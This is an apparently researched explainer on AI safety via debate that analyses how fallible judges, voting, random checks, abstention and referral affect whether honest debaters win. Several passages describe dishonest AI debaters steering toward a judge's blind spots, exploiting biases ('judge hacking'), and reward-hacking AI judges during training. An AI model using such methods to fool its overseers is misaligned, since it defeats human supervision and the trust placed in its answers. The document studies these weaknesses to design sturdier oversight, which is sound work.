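# Debate protocols that tolerate noisy or mistaken judges

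## How a debate is judged, and four ways the judge can be wrong

AI safety via debate is a proposed method for supervising AI systems whose work is too long or too difficult for people to check. Two AI systems argue about a claim in front of a judge, who is usually a person and sometimes a weaker AI model. The judge decides one small part of the dispute, and that decision settles the rest. If the systems are trained to win many such debates, and if the truth is easier to defend than a falsehood, they should learn to tell the truth, even about matters the judge could not have worked out alone. *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposed the method at OpenAI, and researchers have since proved a number of theorems about it. The basic theorems assume a judge who is always right. Real judges are sometimes wrong, and how much this damages a debate depends heavily on where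 their mistakes occur.

### The game

In the original version of debate, both debaters see a question and each states an answer. They take turns making short statements until they reach a limit, and then the judge decides which one wins and which one loses. Irving and colleagues give the example of choosing where to go on vacation. One debater says Alaska, and the other says Bali, which sounds warmer. The first objects that the traveller's passport won't arrive in time, and the second answers that expedited passport service takes only two weeks. The judge now has a single narrow point to consider, and doesn't need a full comparison of Alaska and Bali, provided each debater has used the best reply available. Irving and colleagues picture all the possible arguments about a question as a branching tree. A debate follows one path through the tree, and if both debaters are strong, that path is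 evidence about the whole tree.

Later papers give the tree a stricter form. *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) describes a version in which a *proponent* (Alice, in most papers) defends a claim by splitting it into subclaims and stating which of them are true. Both sides have agreed beforehand on an *aggregation rule*, which turns answers about the subclaims into an answer about the claim. The rule might be "all", so that the claim holds only if every subclaim does, or it might be "most". For example, an AI system doing social science might claim that a statistical assumption is sound, where the test is whether most of the published papers in the area are correct and support it. Each subclaim then concerns one paper. A *challenger* (Bob) picks a subclaim to dispute, the proponent splits that one in turn, and they repeat this for a fixed number of rounds until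 they reach a *leaf*, a subclaim small enough for the judge to decide directly. The side that the judge thinks is right about the leaf wins the debate.

The *depth*, d, is the number of rounds, and the *width*, q, is the number of subclaims in each split, so a full tree has q^d leaves. Ten-way splits make 100 leaves at depth two and a million at depth six, but the judge sees only one leaf in either case. Some protocols skip the descent. In *Debate is efficient with your time* (2026), for example, the proponent simulates a whole computation step by step, the challenger points to one alleged error, and the judge's side checks only that location.

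These rules restrict the debaters for practical reasons. In *Writeup*, Barnes, Christiano and colleagues describe OpenAI experiments from the second half of 2019 in which people debated physics puzzles, such as whether the water level changes when a floating ice cube with an air bubble in it melts. Free-form debates went badly, even with smart judges who spent about an hour on them. The dishonest debater would avoid the weak part of the argument by pretending not to understand a question or by raising a new one. The team therefore limited each round to a single claim from the round before, and decided the whole debate by the judge's view of the last round.

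### A judge who is always right

For their main theorem, Irving and colleagues replaced the human judge with an algorithm, H, which takes a statement and returns true or false. H's running time may grow no faster than a fixed power of the length of its input. Such an algorithm can solve only comparatively easy problems alone, but when it judges a debate between two perfect players with unlimited computing power, it can settle any problem in PSPACE, the class of problems a computer can solve with a moderate amount of memory. Some of these problems would take the computer an exponentially long time.

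Counting primes shows how such a weak judge can do this. Directly counting the primes below some enormous number would mean testing far too many candidates. In the debate, the proponent states the count for the whole range and for its lower half, which fixes the count for the upper half. If the total is false, the count for at least one half is also false, and the challenger says which. The proponent then splits that half in the same way, and this repeats until the disputed range contains a single number, which H tests for primality. An honest challenger can therefore trace any false total to a false claim about a single number, which H will detect.

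Researchers describe what a debate protocol should guarantee with two terms from the theory of interactive proofs. *Completeness* means that an honest proponent of a true claim wins, whatever the challenger does. *Soundness* means that the proponent of a false claim loses to an honest challenger, whatever the proponent does. In *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate*, Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2023) state both as probabilities. A true claim must win with probability at least c and a false one with probability at most s, where c is above one half and s is below it. When the judge's answers are fixed and correct, their protocols reach c = 1 and s = 0, so the honest side always wins.

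In that work the judge is an *oracle*, a black box that receives a yes-or-no question and returns an answer. Li and colleagues note that all earlier theory of debate treats human judgment as a black box too. Brown-Cohen and colleagues motivate their model with an AI system that drafts a long legal contract, where "correctness is defined by human judgement". On that understanding a fixed oracle cannot be wrong about a leaf, because there is no correct answer separate from its judgment. This is tolerable when the question is whether a clause reads clearly, but much less so when it is whether a piece of code has a security hole, which has an answer whatever the reviewer thinks.

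None of these authors took the idealisation for a description of people. Irving and colleagues wrote that their theory models judges as "limited but free of error", and asked for something richer. Brown-Cohen and colleagues extended their own theorems to judges whose answers vary at random, then left open what happens when the oracle is simply wrong about some questions. They suggested two versions of the problem: errors on an arbitrary subset of limited size, and arbitrary errors on a subset that chance has picked. (A perfect judge would not cure every trouble. A proponent may also build an argument whose flaw neither debater can find, which is the problem of *obfuscated arguments*.)

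### Four models of error

The mildest assumption about a fallible judge is *random error* at rate δ, which means that each answer the judge gives is wrong with probability δ, independently of the others. A judge who misreads a word or presses the wrong button behaves roughly like this. Because the errors are independent, a judge who makes a mistake will probably answer correctly if asked the same question again.

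A *systematic error* is one the judge makes whenever a particular question, or a particular kind of question, comes up. *Cognitive Science*, a research agenda from the UK's AI Security Institute, lists idiosyncratic priors, limited attention, cognitive biases, flawed reasoning and moral blind spots as sources of such errors in people who supervise AI. Asking the same person twice does little to correct these errors, and asking a second person helps only if that person doesn't share the fault.

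Nobody has a list of all the systematic errors a judge will make, so theorists often bound the number of errors instead. Under an *ε-fraction of errors*, the judge is wrong on at most a fraction ε of questions, but we don't know which ones. Chen, Kalai and Xi (2026) use a similar idea in *How to Avoid Debate*, which studies verification with one AI system instead of two. They call a computation robust if its output stays the same when at most a small fraction of the answers it relies on change. They consider this a natural requirement when people supply the answers, because people make mistakes and a result that a few mistakes could overturn would not mean much.

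The ε assumption limits the share of questions the judge gets wrong, but it can mislead because that share depends on which questions are counted. Chen and colleagues count the questions that arise in one particular computation. One could also count the questions people meet in ordinary life. A judge who errs on 1% of everyday questions may err on every leaf of a debate about exotic mathematics, if such mathematics makes up less than 1% of everyday questions.

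The last model adds an assumption about the debaters. Errors are *steerable* if a debater can predict where the judge will go wrong and lead the debate there. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) uses the term *judge hacking* for when an AI system exploits a judge's beliefs and biases. A debater can steer toward systematic errors but not purely random ones, because errors must persist long enough for the debater to learn them. Training is a good opportunity to do so, because a system that debates the same judge thousands of times is rewarded whenever it happens to find a weakness.

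### One hundred leaves

A smaller version of the prime-counting game covers the numbers from 1 to 100. It has 100 leaves, each the question "is this number prime?", and the correct total is 25.

Suppose first that the judge checks every number without any debate, and makes a random error 1% of the time. The chance of getting all 100 right is 0.99 multiplied by itself 100 times, or about 0.37. So the judge makes at least one mistake 63% of the time. For a claim under the "all" rule, with 100 true leaves, this means that the judge would reject the claim in 63% of attempts although nothing is wrong with it. (Under "most" a stray mistake or two would hardly ever matter. The rule decides how much damage an error does.)

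Debate removes this accumulation because the judge answers only one question, after at most seven rounds of halving narrow 100 numbers to one. If the proponent is honest, a dishonest challenger can lead the debate to any leaf and still win only 1% of the time, because no leaf is more likely to fool the judge than any other. If the proponent is lying, an honest challenger can lead the debate to a leaf where the proponent's claim is false, and loses only 1% of the time. Debate is therefore as accurate as the judge's answer to a single question. In the terms of Brown-Cohen and colleagues, c is 0.99 and s is 0.01.

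Another judge could have the same 1% error rate, but with an error that is systematic rather than random. This judge answers correctly for 99 of the numbers from 1 to 100 but firmly believes that 91, which is 7 × 13, is prime. Testing it on numbers drawn at random from that range would again give an accuracy of 99%.

An honest proponent says there are 25 primes. A dishonest challenger who knows that the judge thinks 91 is prime disputes the upper half, then the upper part of that, and keeps choosing whichever range contains 91. The proponent gives true counts at each step and finally has to say that the range containing only 91 has no primes. The judge disagrees, and the challenger wins. Because this happens every time, completeness falls from 0.99 to zero.

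Soundness also fails. A dishonest proponent announces 26 primes, correctly counting 15 up to 50 but claiming 11 above, which is one too many. At each split, the proponent puts the surplus prime in the part that contains 91. The honest challenger sees where the lie is and correctly follows it at each split, but the judge then wrongly confirms that 91 is prime. Choosing another part wouldn't have helped the challenger, because all the other counts are true. So both debaters can steer the debate, the challenger by choosing which part to follow and the proponent by choosing where to put the falsehood. The proponent has even more control in an ordinary-language debate, because there are many ways to split a claim and the proponent picks one.

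One could fairly object that this example places the blind spot by hand. Suppose instead that each of the 100 leaves independently has a 1% chance of being a question that the judge always gets wrong. By the same calculation as before, 37% of arguments contain no such leaf, and in those the honest side is safe. The other 63% contain at least one, and under the "all" rule a challenger who can find one will always defeat a true claim. The accumulated error that debate seemed to remove returns in full, because the challenger searches all 100 leaves for a mistake even though the judge reads only one.

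The risk falls back to 1% only if at most about one leaf in 10,000 is bad. For a tree with a million leaves, the limit is about one in 100 million. No experiment with human judges could measure an error rate that low.

The average can also understate how well a judge will do in a debate. A judge who recognizes primes reliably up to 100 but not above it may score badly on a general test of primes, yet will judge a debate about the number of primes up to 100 perfectly well. A debate needs its judge to be right on the leaves that the debaters can reach and would want to reach, and average accuracy on other questions is weak evidence of that.

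### Debaters and weak spots

Irving and colleagues gave a small example of this in 2018, with a machine as the judge. They trained an image classifier to recognise handwritten digits from six visible pixels, then had two debaters take turns revealing pixels of an image the judge could not see. One debater argued for the true digit, and the other argued for a false digit it had to commit to in advance. Both chose their pixels using a search that could consult the judge, so they could predict its reactions very well. The judge was right 59.4% of the time with six random pixels and 88.9% of the time with pixels from the debate.

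The remaining errors, however, were distributed differently. On random pixels, the judge's confusions were scattered fairly widely over the digits, but in the debates the successful lies clustered on 8 and 9. It was particularly easy to pass off a 5 as an 8, or a 4 as a 9. Irving and colleagues suspected that the rules were the cause. Debaters could reveal only pixels that carried ink, so an honest debater could not point to the blank space that rules out an 8. A lying debater could find this weakness by searching over possible moves, without understanding why it existed.

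Human judges are vulnerable to something similar. Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026), in *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, found that rhetoric aimed at known biases moved verdicts by 8.6 percentage points towards the side that used it. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026) used an AI model as the judge during training. It calls hacking the judge the default outcome with current models and protocols unless the rules restrict the players.

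This affects how to interpret any figure for a judge's accuracy. In the experiments of Carro and colleagues, the debaters argued for statements that the researchers had assigned to them. Carro and colleagues note that their results therefore concern average-case robustness. The results don't measure the worst case over all the claims that an adversarial debater could reach. Barnes and colleagues had already partly accounted for the worst case in their rules. When several objections were still in dispute and they had no principled way to choose which one to pursue, they let the malicious debater choose.

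## Asking several judges, and checking leaves at random

Two simple remedies for a fallible judge barely change the debaters' rules. One is to have several judges evaluate the disputed leaf and follow the majority. This removes random errors with little extra judging, but it doesn't correct systematic ones. The other is to draw leaves at random instead of letting the debaters choose them. This stops debaters from steering the judge to particular leaves, but it easily misses a flaw that appears in only a few.

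### Majority voting on a single leaf

Suppose an odd number n of judges vote on a leaf, and each is wrong with probability δ, independently of the others. The majority is wrong if at least (n + 1)/2 of them are, which happens with probability

M = Σ C(n, k) · δ^k · (1 − δ)^(n − k), summed over k from (n + 1)/2 to n.

Here C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose which k of the n judges are wrong. If δ is 20%, the majority of three judges is wrong 10.4% of the time, the majority of five 5.8%, and the majority of eleven about 1.2%. The eleven votes can also come from one judge who answers eleven times, provided the errors are independent.

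The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021) describes Condorcet's theorem of 1785, which assumes that voters are independent and that each is right with the same probability, above one half. Under these assumptions, the majority becomes more reliable as the group grows, and its chance of being right tends to 1.

Hoeffding's inequality gives the speed. On average a share δ of the votes is wrong, so for the majority to be wrong, the actual share must exceed its average by at least ½ − δ. The inequality bounds the probability of such a deviation:

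M ≤ e^(−2n(½ − δ)²).

Collecting ln(1/η) / (2(½ − δ)²) votes is therefore enough to push the error below a target η. The bound is loose for small groups (it gives 14% for the eleven judges above, but the true figure is 1.2%), but it shows how the number of votes needed grows as judges become less accurate. An error of one in a million takes at most 77 votes if each judge is wrong 20% of the time, and at most 691 if each is wrong 40% of the time.

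Brown-Cohen and colleagues apply the same effect to whole debates. They require only a fixed gap between completeness and soundness, because repeating the debate and taking the majority outcome widens the gap. Repetition works in their model because they assume that every answer from the judge is an independent random variable.

Repeated votes don't reduce the error if it is systematic rather than random. A judge who always gets the same 20% of questions wrong gives the same wrong answer to each of them in all eleven votes, so the error rate is still 20%. Repeating the debate doesn't help either, since a challenger can lead all eleven debates to the same question the judge gets wrong.

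Adding votes can also raise the error rate. A judge who is wrong 5% of the time on three quarters of questions and 65% of the time on the remaining quarter again has an average error of 20%. Eleven votes almost eliminate errors on the easy questions, but the majority is now wrong 85% of the time on the hard ones, and the overall error rises slightly, to 21%. With unlimited votes it would reach 25%. The Stanford entry gives the general rule that, as votes are added, the majority's accuracy approaches the share of cases in which the circumstances favour the truth, plus half the share in which they favour neither side. A debater who can steer the debate will pick from the hard quarter, where extra votes make a wrong verdict more likely.

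### Votes that go wrong together

Eleven different judges are only partly independent of each other. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that people aren't independent just because they never talk to each other, since they may still rely on the same evidence, concepts and methods. In a debate, the judges also read the same transcript, and one of the people who wrote it may have wanted to mislead them.

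A small model shows what this costs. With probability r, all the judges give one shared answer, perhaps because they all fell for the same argument or all saw through it. Otherwise they vote independently. The errors of any two judges then have correlation r, and the majority is wrong with probability

rδ + (1 − r)M.

For eleven judges with δ = 20% and r = 0.2, this comes to 4.9%, about four times the figure for independent judges. Adding judges brings M toward zero but does not change rδ, so the error cannot fall below 4%.

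Statisticians often express the loss as an effective number of judges. Correlation r multiplies the variance of the average vote by 1 + (n − 1)r, so n correlated judges pin down the average only as well as

n / (1 + (n − 1)r)

independent ones. Eleven judges with r = 0.2 count as 3.7, and no number of judges counts for more than 1/r, which is five. The value 0.2 is a realistic one for AI judges: Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, measured 0.21 in a bank of ten, which made the ten worth about 3.5.

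The effective number describes how much information the votes contain. Hossain and colleagues warn that it doesn't predict how often the majority will be right, and a result in *Aggregation of Correlated Votes and Condorcet's Jury Theorem* (Kaniovski, 2008) explains why. Correlations between pairs of judges don't determine how often six or more of the eleven fail together. If the judges have no dependence beyond these pairwise correlations, Kaniovski's formula for eleven judges with δ = 20% gives an error of 1.2% + 43.6% × r, valid up to r = 0.2. At r = 0.2 the error is 9.9%, twice what the shared-answer model gives for the same correlation. Kaniovski also constructs voting patterns in which a small correlation doesn't affect how often the majority is right. Anyone who wants to rely on a panel of judges should therefore measure how often the majority fails on questions with known answers.

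### Computing with noisy answers

Long before anyone proposed AI debate, Feige, Raghavan and colleagues (1994) worked out how many questions a procedure must ask to compute something reliably when some of the answers are wrong. In *Computing with Noisy Information*, each answer is independently wrong with a constant probability below one half, and the final result must be right with probability at least 1 − η, for some small η.

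A generic method starts with a procedure that asks d questions when all answers are correct, and repeats each question enough times that the majority answer is wrong with probability at most η/d. The chance that any of the d majorities is wrong is then at most η. Each question takes a number of repetitions proportional to log(d/η), so the total is proportional to d · log(d/η). If a judge with 20% random error reads all 100 leaves of a tree, and the final result may be wrong 1% of the time, Hoeffding's bound gives 53 votes per leaf. For a million leaves, it gives 103, about twice as many for a tree 10,000 times larger.

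The main result of Feige and colleagues is that some functions can avoid the logarithm of the tree's size and others cannot. Without noise, all the functions below take N questions for N leaves. With noise, up to constant factors, they take:

| Rule for N leaves | Questions under independent noise |
|---|---|
| All are true, or at least one is | N · log(1/η) |
| At least K are true | N · log(m/η), where m is the smaller of K and N − K |
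| An even number are true | N · log(N/η) |

The "all" rule needs fewer questions than "most" because a single confirmed falsehood settles the result. Each leaf can be checked a few times, with further questions saved for leaves that come back false. "Most" needs more questions because any one leaf might tip the result in a near-tie, so every leaf has to be judged correctly. These bounds cover the worst case, whereas the earlier observation that a stray mistake hardly ever matters under "most" concerned claims with a comfortable margin.

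Later work made the picture sharper. For the rule "at least K of N", where K is at most about half of N, Gu, Li and Xu (2025), in *Tight Bounds for Noisy Computation of High-Influence Functions, Connectivity, and Threshold*, found the exact number of questions up to lower-order terms:

N · ln(K/η) / ((1 − 2δ) · ln((1 − δ)/δ)).

For a "most" verdict over 100 leaves, with δ = 20% and η = 1%, this suggests roughly ten questions per leaf instead of 53, because a good procedure stops asking about a leaf once the answers are clear enough. In *A Unified Lower Bound on the Noisy Query Complexity of Boolean Functions*, Gu, Li and Xu (2026) then proved a lower bound for every yes-or-no function. If I is the number of leaves that would each change the result if flipped alone, averaged over all possible inputs, then the number of noisy questions must grow at least as fast as I · log I. An aggregation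 rule that is sensitive to many individual leaves therefore always requires many questions to a noisy judge.

A debate avoids most of this repeated judging, because only one leaf needs a majority vote. If the judge errs at random 20% of the time, the majority of 13 votes is wrong less than 1% of the time, however large the tree is.

All these figures depend on errors being independent, but much less on the error rate being the same for every question. The methods of Feige and colleagues still work if an adversary sets the accuracy of each answer, as long as it never drops below a fixed level above one half. So they still work when a debater steers towards the leaves the judge finds hardest, if the judge's accuracy on those leaves stays above that level and its errors are independent.

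These guarantees fail if asking a question again just repeats the same error. *An Optimal Sorting Algorithm for Persistent Random Comparison Faults* (Geissmann, Leucci and colleagues, 2025) studies how to sort n items when some comparisons are wrong and repeating a comparison always gives the same result. If errors were independent each time, about n · log(n/η) comparisons would sort the items perfectly with probability 1 − η. With persistent errors, no procedure can reliably sort them perfectly, however many comparisons it makes. But for error rates below 25%, Geissmann and colleagues' algorithm very probably puts every item within a distance proportional to log n of its true place, and they prove that no algorithm can do substantially better.

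The algorithm achieves this result by comparing each item with many others, so several comparisons bear on the same fact and one wrong comparison does little harm. It also helps that the errors are random, whereas in a debate the proponent may have looked for the judge's errors before choosing how to split the claim.

### Does rewording make errors independent?

Chen and colleagues suggest making human judgments more robust by rephrasing the question or asking several people, then taking the majority answer. Rephrasing takes only one judge, but whether it works depends on where the error comes from. A judge who misread a double negative may answer correctly when the question is reworded. But a judge who believes that 91 is prime will probably give the same wrong answer to "Is 91 prime?" and "Is it true that 91 has no divisors except 1 and itself?"

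Asking the judge "Is 7 × 13 equal to 91?" would bring out the truth, but that is a different question, and someone has to know where the judge's mistake lies to think of it. UK AISI draws this distinction in general terms. Repeating a question enough times overcomes random noise, but overcoming a systematic error requires different questions. In the prime-counting debate, one could let the honest challenger split the last claim once more and point to the factor 7. This would change the debate, and more votes on the original leaf would not achieve the same result.

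Experiments with AI judges give little support for treating rewordings as separate votes. Hossain and colleagues tested five models with two prompt formats, one in which the judge compared two responses directly and one in which it rated them first. On their main dataset, errors were no more correlated between judges that shared a format than between judges with different formats. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, found that a panel of nine models was worth about two independent judges under each of three prompts. Both experiments changed the instructions rather than paraphrasing a claim, and Kohli didn't mix prompts within a panel. Still, the results suggest that judges' shared errors come mostly from something other than the wording. A cautious protocol would treat votes on rewordings as repeated votes from one judge, and would not let either debater write the rewordings.

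### Drawing leaves at random

Random checks prevent either debater from steering the judge to particular leaves. The proponent writes out the whole argument, down to the answers at the leaves, and the judge examines a few leaves chosen at random. The proponent must commit to every answer before learning which leaves the judge will check, or else it could fix only those answers. The protocols of Chen and colleagues enforce this with a checksum or a cryptographic commitment to the full list of answers.

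Call a leaf flawed if the proponent's answer to it is false, and let f be the share of flawed leaves. One random check misses the flaws with probability 1 − f, and n independent draws all miss with probability (1 − f)^n. If the judge is always right, n checks therefore find at least one flawed leaf with probability

1 − (1 − f)^n.

To have a 95% chance of finding a flawed leaf, the judge needs about n = 3/f random checks, where f is the fraction of leaves that are flawed. This is 29 checks if 10% of the leaves are flawed, and 299 if 1% are. In the prime-counting example, a proponent who announces 26 primes below 100 needs only one false leaf, and a judge who makes ten random checks will find it less than 10% of the time. If a tree has a million leaves and one is false, the judge has to read 950,000 different leaves for a 95% chance of finding it, whereas in a debate an honest challenger would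 lead the judge to it.

How small f can be depends on the aggregation rule. Under "all", a single false leaf can hold up a false claim. Under "most", if only 40% of the leaves are true, the proponent has to lie about more than 10% of them to claim a majority, and 29 perfect checks will usually expose this. Chen and colleagues prove a general version for robust computations: if a false result requires more than a share ε of false answers, a number of checks proportional to 1/ε is enough. (Uniform draws also treat every subclaim as equally important, which weighted sampling tries to correct.)

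### False alarms

A real judge will also reject some leaves that are true. Suppose each check has a random error δ. In an honest argument every leaf is true, so the judge flags a random leaf with probability δ. In a flawed argument, a random leaf is true with probability 1 − f, and the judge flags it by mistake with probability δ. With probability f it is false, and the judge correctly flags it with probability 1 − δ. Together this gives

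(1 − f)δ + f(1 − δ) = δ + f(1 − 2δ).

The difference between the two kinds of argument is only f(1 − 2δ). It disappears as δ approaches one half.

The verdict has to depend on the number of alarms, because with δ = 5% and 100 checks, even an honest argument produces at least one alarm 99.4% of the time. An honest argument should produce about 5 alarms, and an argument with 10% flawed leaves about 14. A rule that rejects at ten or more alarms wrongly rejects the honest argument 2.8% of the time and wrongly accepts the flawed one 9.2% of the time.

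Counting becomes expensive when flaws are rare. If the threshold lies halfway between the two rates, Hoeffding's inequality bounds each kind of mistake by e^(−n f²(1 − 2δ)²/2), so it is enough to make

n = 2 ln(1/η) / (f²(1 − 2δ)²)

checks. The number grows with 1/f², whereas for a perfect judge it grows with 1/f. The bound is again too pessimistic, and the noisy figures in this table come from the usual normal approximation, with a 5% chance of either mistake:

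| Share of flawed leaves | Checks with a perfect judge | Checks with 5% random error |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 29 | about 110 |
| 1% | 299 | about 6,900 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | about 640,000 |

The last figure falls from 640,000 questions to about 4,300 if the judge rechecks each alarm, which is also what keeps the number of questions low under the "all" rule. For f = 0.1%, the judge checks 3,200 randomly drawn leaves once each. An honest argument will produce about 160 false alarms. The protocol then takes seven more votes on each of these leaves and rejects the argument only if a majority confirms at least one alarm. With 5% random error per vote, a majority of seven is wrong about once in 5,000 times, so the honest argument fails about 3% of the time, and the procedure still catches the flawed one about 95% of the time.

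This saving again relies on the judge making fresh errors each time. If the judge always wrongly rejects certain true leaves, the seven extra votes will confirm the false alarm, and one such leaf in the sample is enough to reject an honest argument. The plain count is slower but avoids this problem because it doesn't rely on repeated votes. Suppose the judge is systematically wrong on at most a share ε of an argument's leaves. The judge would then flag at most a share ε of the leaves in an honest argument. If a share f of a dishonest argument's leaves are flawed, the judge would flag at least a share f − ε of its leaves, even if the proponent hides as many flaws as possible where the judge misses them. With enough random checks, the count can therefore separate the two whenever f is greater than 2ε.

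Here too, ε depends on which questions are counted, and the proponent writes the leaves. If the proponent fills most of an argument with leaves that the judge gets wrong, even a random draw will usually pick one of them.

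## Letting the judge answer "cannot tell" or give a probability

Voting and random checks both assume a judge who answers "true" or "false" to every question. A judge who can't tell whether a leaf is true has to guess, and the guess counts as much as a confident verdict. A protocol can instead let the judge say "cannot tell" or give a probability. This removes some errors, but the debaters still need a score when the judge doesn't decide, and most of the obvious scores give one debater a reason to confuse the judge.

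### What a blank costs

Statisticians call permission to refuse an answer a *reject option*. C. K. Chow worked out when to use it, in papers of 1957 and 1970 on pattern recognition. Suppose a right answer costs nothing, a wrong one costs 1 and a refusal costs c. A judge who thinks a claim is true with probability p expects to pay 1 − p for answering "true" and p for answering "false". Refusing is cheaper than either when

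c < p < 1 − c.

*Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) gives an example where the penalty for refusing to answer is 20% of the penalty for an error (c = 0.2). The judge should then say "true" only if its probability p that the claim is true is above 80% and, by the same reasoning, "false" only if p is below 20%. If the penalty for refusing is at least half the penalty for an error, the judge should always answer. Refusing must also carry a higher penalty than a right answer, as the survey *Machine Learning with a Reject Option* (2021) notes, because otherwise the judge would do best never to answer.

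Blanks also do less harm than errors when several judges vote. If e of n votes are wrong and s are blank, then n − e − s are right, and the truth wins if the right votes outnumber the wrong ones:

n − e − s > e, or 2e + s < n.

Coding theorists use the same inequality for messages in which some symbols arrive wrong and others, called *erasures*, don't arrive. With eleven votes, the majority is still correct after five errors, ten blanks, or three errors and four blanks. A blank reduces the correct answer's lead by half as much as a wrong vote does, because a wrong vote also adds one to the wrong answer.

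It doesn't follow that unsure judges should always stay silent. A blank in place of a right vote costs the truth one vote, so a judge who is right 55% of the time still helps a little, on average, by voting. Whether the panel benefits depends on who else is on it. Suppose one judge is right 90% of the time and two others 55%, all independently. The majority of the three is right only 75% of the time. If the two weak judges abstain, the remaining one is right 90% of the time. (The ideal is to weight each vote by ln(p/(1 − p)), which is 2.2 for the strong judge and 0.2 for each weak one. A blank comes much closer to that than an equal vote does.)

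### What the debaters get when the judge abstains

A single leaf decides the result of a debate, and the debaters can predict whether the judge will abstain on it. A leaf is unclear if the judge would abstain on it. If a judge who had to answer would side with the truth on 55% of unclear leaves, a dishonest debater who steers the debate to one would win 45% of the time. The scores below count a win as 1, and the last row instead assumes a judge who errs on 10% of unclear leaves.

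| What happens on an unclear leaf | Dishonest proponent, false claim | Dishonest challenger, true claim |
|---|---|---|
| The judge must guess | 0.45 | 0.45 |
| Draw, half a win each | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Loss for the proponent | 0 | 1 |
| Referral to a better judge | 0.10 | 0.10 |

If a judge who would guess right 55% of the time declares a draw instead, the dishonest debater's score rises from 0.45 to 0.50, which wipes out the honest debater's advantage. In their 2019 rules, Barnes and colleagues reasoned that honest play is optimal if the judge prefers honesty more than half the time against every dishonest strategy. Guessing narrowly meets that condition, but declaring a draw does not.

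Counting the abstention as a loss for the proponent stops the proponent's attack but lets the challenger use the same attack. No other fixed split of the win prevents both attacks, because the proponent's share v and the challenger's share 1 − v can't both be below 0.45. Giving neither side anything would deter both attacks, but an honest debater would also go unrewarded, and a debater who expects to lose would lose nothing by muddying the argument.

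The challenger's gain depends on how common unclear leaves are. Suppose a claim under the "all" rule has 100 true leaves, each with a 1% chance of being unclear. A challenger who can find unclear leaves blocks 63% of such claims if abstention counts as a loss, compared with about 28% if the judge must guess. The honest proponent's defence is to split the claim differently, so that every leaf is clear.

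Experience with people suggests that judges often struggle to be as confident as a debate requires. *Debate update* (Barnes and Christiano, 2020) describes physics debates in which the honest and dishonest sides sometimes disagreed only about whether a step was almost certain or 96% likely. The judge often had to be at least 99% confident at a leaf to favour the honest side, which Barnes and Christiano thought was probably unreasonable to expect. Ambiguous wording causes the same trouble. Barnes and colleagues rejected a rule that whoever makes an ambiguous argument loses, because honest debaters inevitably say ambiguous things too.

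There is still a case for putting the burden of proof on the proponent. Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) point out in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* that when a judge's verdicts serve as training rewards, accepting a wrong answer teaches a system that flawed reasoning is acceptable, whereas rejecting a good answer only withholds a reward. This is a good argument about the proponent's training, but it leaves out the challenger's. In a game with one winner, rejecting a good answer also rewards the challenger for obstructing it.

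One of the judge prompts in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* requires the judge to mark a mathematical solution incorrect if it relies on an advanced outside result without a complete proof, since the proponent might cite a theorem that doesn't exist. A correct solution that cites a real but advanced theorem without proving it also loses. This default seems worthwhile despite such losses for a system that is learning to write checkable proofs, but it would be a poor rule for a medical question where the best evidence is a trial the judge can't inspect.

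### Replay and referral

Replaying the debate when the judge abstains avoids having to score the abstention, but it gives a dishonest debater more attempts. Suppose that on some leaf the judge abstains 80% of the time, answers correctly 15% of the time and answers wrongly 5% of the time, independently each time it is asked. If an abstention counts as a loss for the proponent, a dishonest proponent wins 5% of these debates. If the debate instead returns to the same leaf until the judge decides, the dishonest proponent wins 25%, because 5 of every 20 decisions are wrong. If the judge always abstains on that leaf, the debate never ends.

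Barnes and Christiano had a similar problem with debaters who kept steering back to the same question, so they made debaters give up a small part of their score to choose where the debate goes next. A rule like this would also deduct points for replays, though it can't make an unclear leaf clear. A replay is more useful if the proponent has to split the unclear leaf further, because the judge then faces a new question.

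Referral does better than the other rules in the table because its result depends on the truth, whereas a draw or an automatic loss is the same whoever is lying. But it needs a better judge and a rule for when to call one. Jung, Brahman and Choi (2024) give such a rule in *Trust or Escalate* for AI judges that compare two texts. They take a sample of comparisons that people have already judged and start with a very high confidence threshold, such as 0.999. They then lower it step by step, each time computing an upper bound on how often people disagree with the verdicts above the threshold, and stop before that bound exceeds their chosen tolerance. Cases below the threshold go to a stronger model, which has its own threshold.

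Their theorem guarantees, with high probability over the choice of sample, that the judge agrees with people at the target rate on the cases it decides. In a test on summaries with a target of 90%, the method met the target in 90.8% of 1,000 random splits while deciding 55.7% of cases, whereas GPT-4 never met the target when it judged every case.

This guarantee doesn't carry over to debate. It holds for new cases drawn from the same source as the sample, and debaters choose their leaves. Agreement with people also isn't truth, so a mistake that most people share passes through untouched. And referral costs more the harder the cases are. Li, Miao and colleagues (2026), in *JEV-as-a-Judge*, paired JEV, a very cheap AI judge that returns only probabilities, with the stronger GPT-6. The cheap judge passed on 25% of comparisons from an ordinary benchmark and 65% from one made up of difficult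 knowledge, reasoning, mathematics and code. Debaters who profit from unclear leaves could push that share close to 100%. (Referral also works between unlike judges: *Codifying the Judge* (2026) has a panel of small programs vote first, and sends a case to a language model if they all abstain or nearly tie.)

No published theorem about debate appears to cover a judge who may abstain, but a simple bound follows if abstention counts against the proponent and the honest side plays perfectly. Let a be the highest probability that the judge says "true" to a false leaf the debaters can reach. Let b be the highest probability that the judge fails to say "true" to a reachable true leaf, whether through error or abstention. Then the proponent of a false claim wins with probability at most a, and the proponent of a true claim wins with probability at least 1 − b. Replacing a guess with an abstention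 lowers a or raises b. A protocol designer would have to show that honest proponents can keep b small, and nobody seems to have done this for ordinary language.

### Scoring probabilities

Answers on a scale avoid the sharp line between deciding and abstaining, but they need careful scoring. Barnes and Christiano wanted their debaters to state probabilities, since honest experts are often unsure, but noticed that declaring the debater with the better answer the winner then no longer works. Suppose an honest debater correctly says that a claim is 98% likely, and a dishonest one says 99.99%. The dishonest debater wins 98% of the time, because 99.99% looks like the better answer whenever the claim turns out true. Training debaters to win would therefore teach them to exaggerate their confidence.

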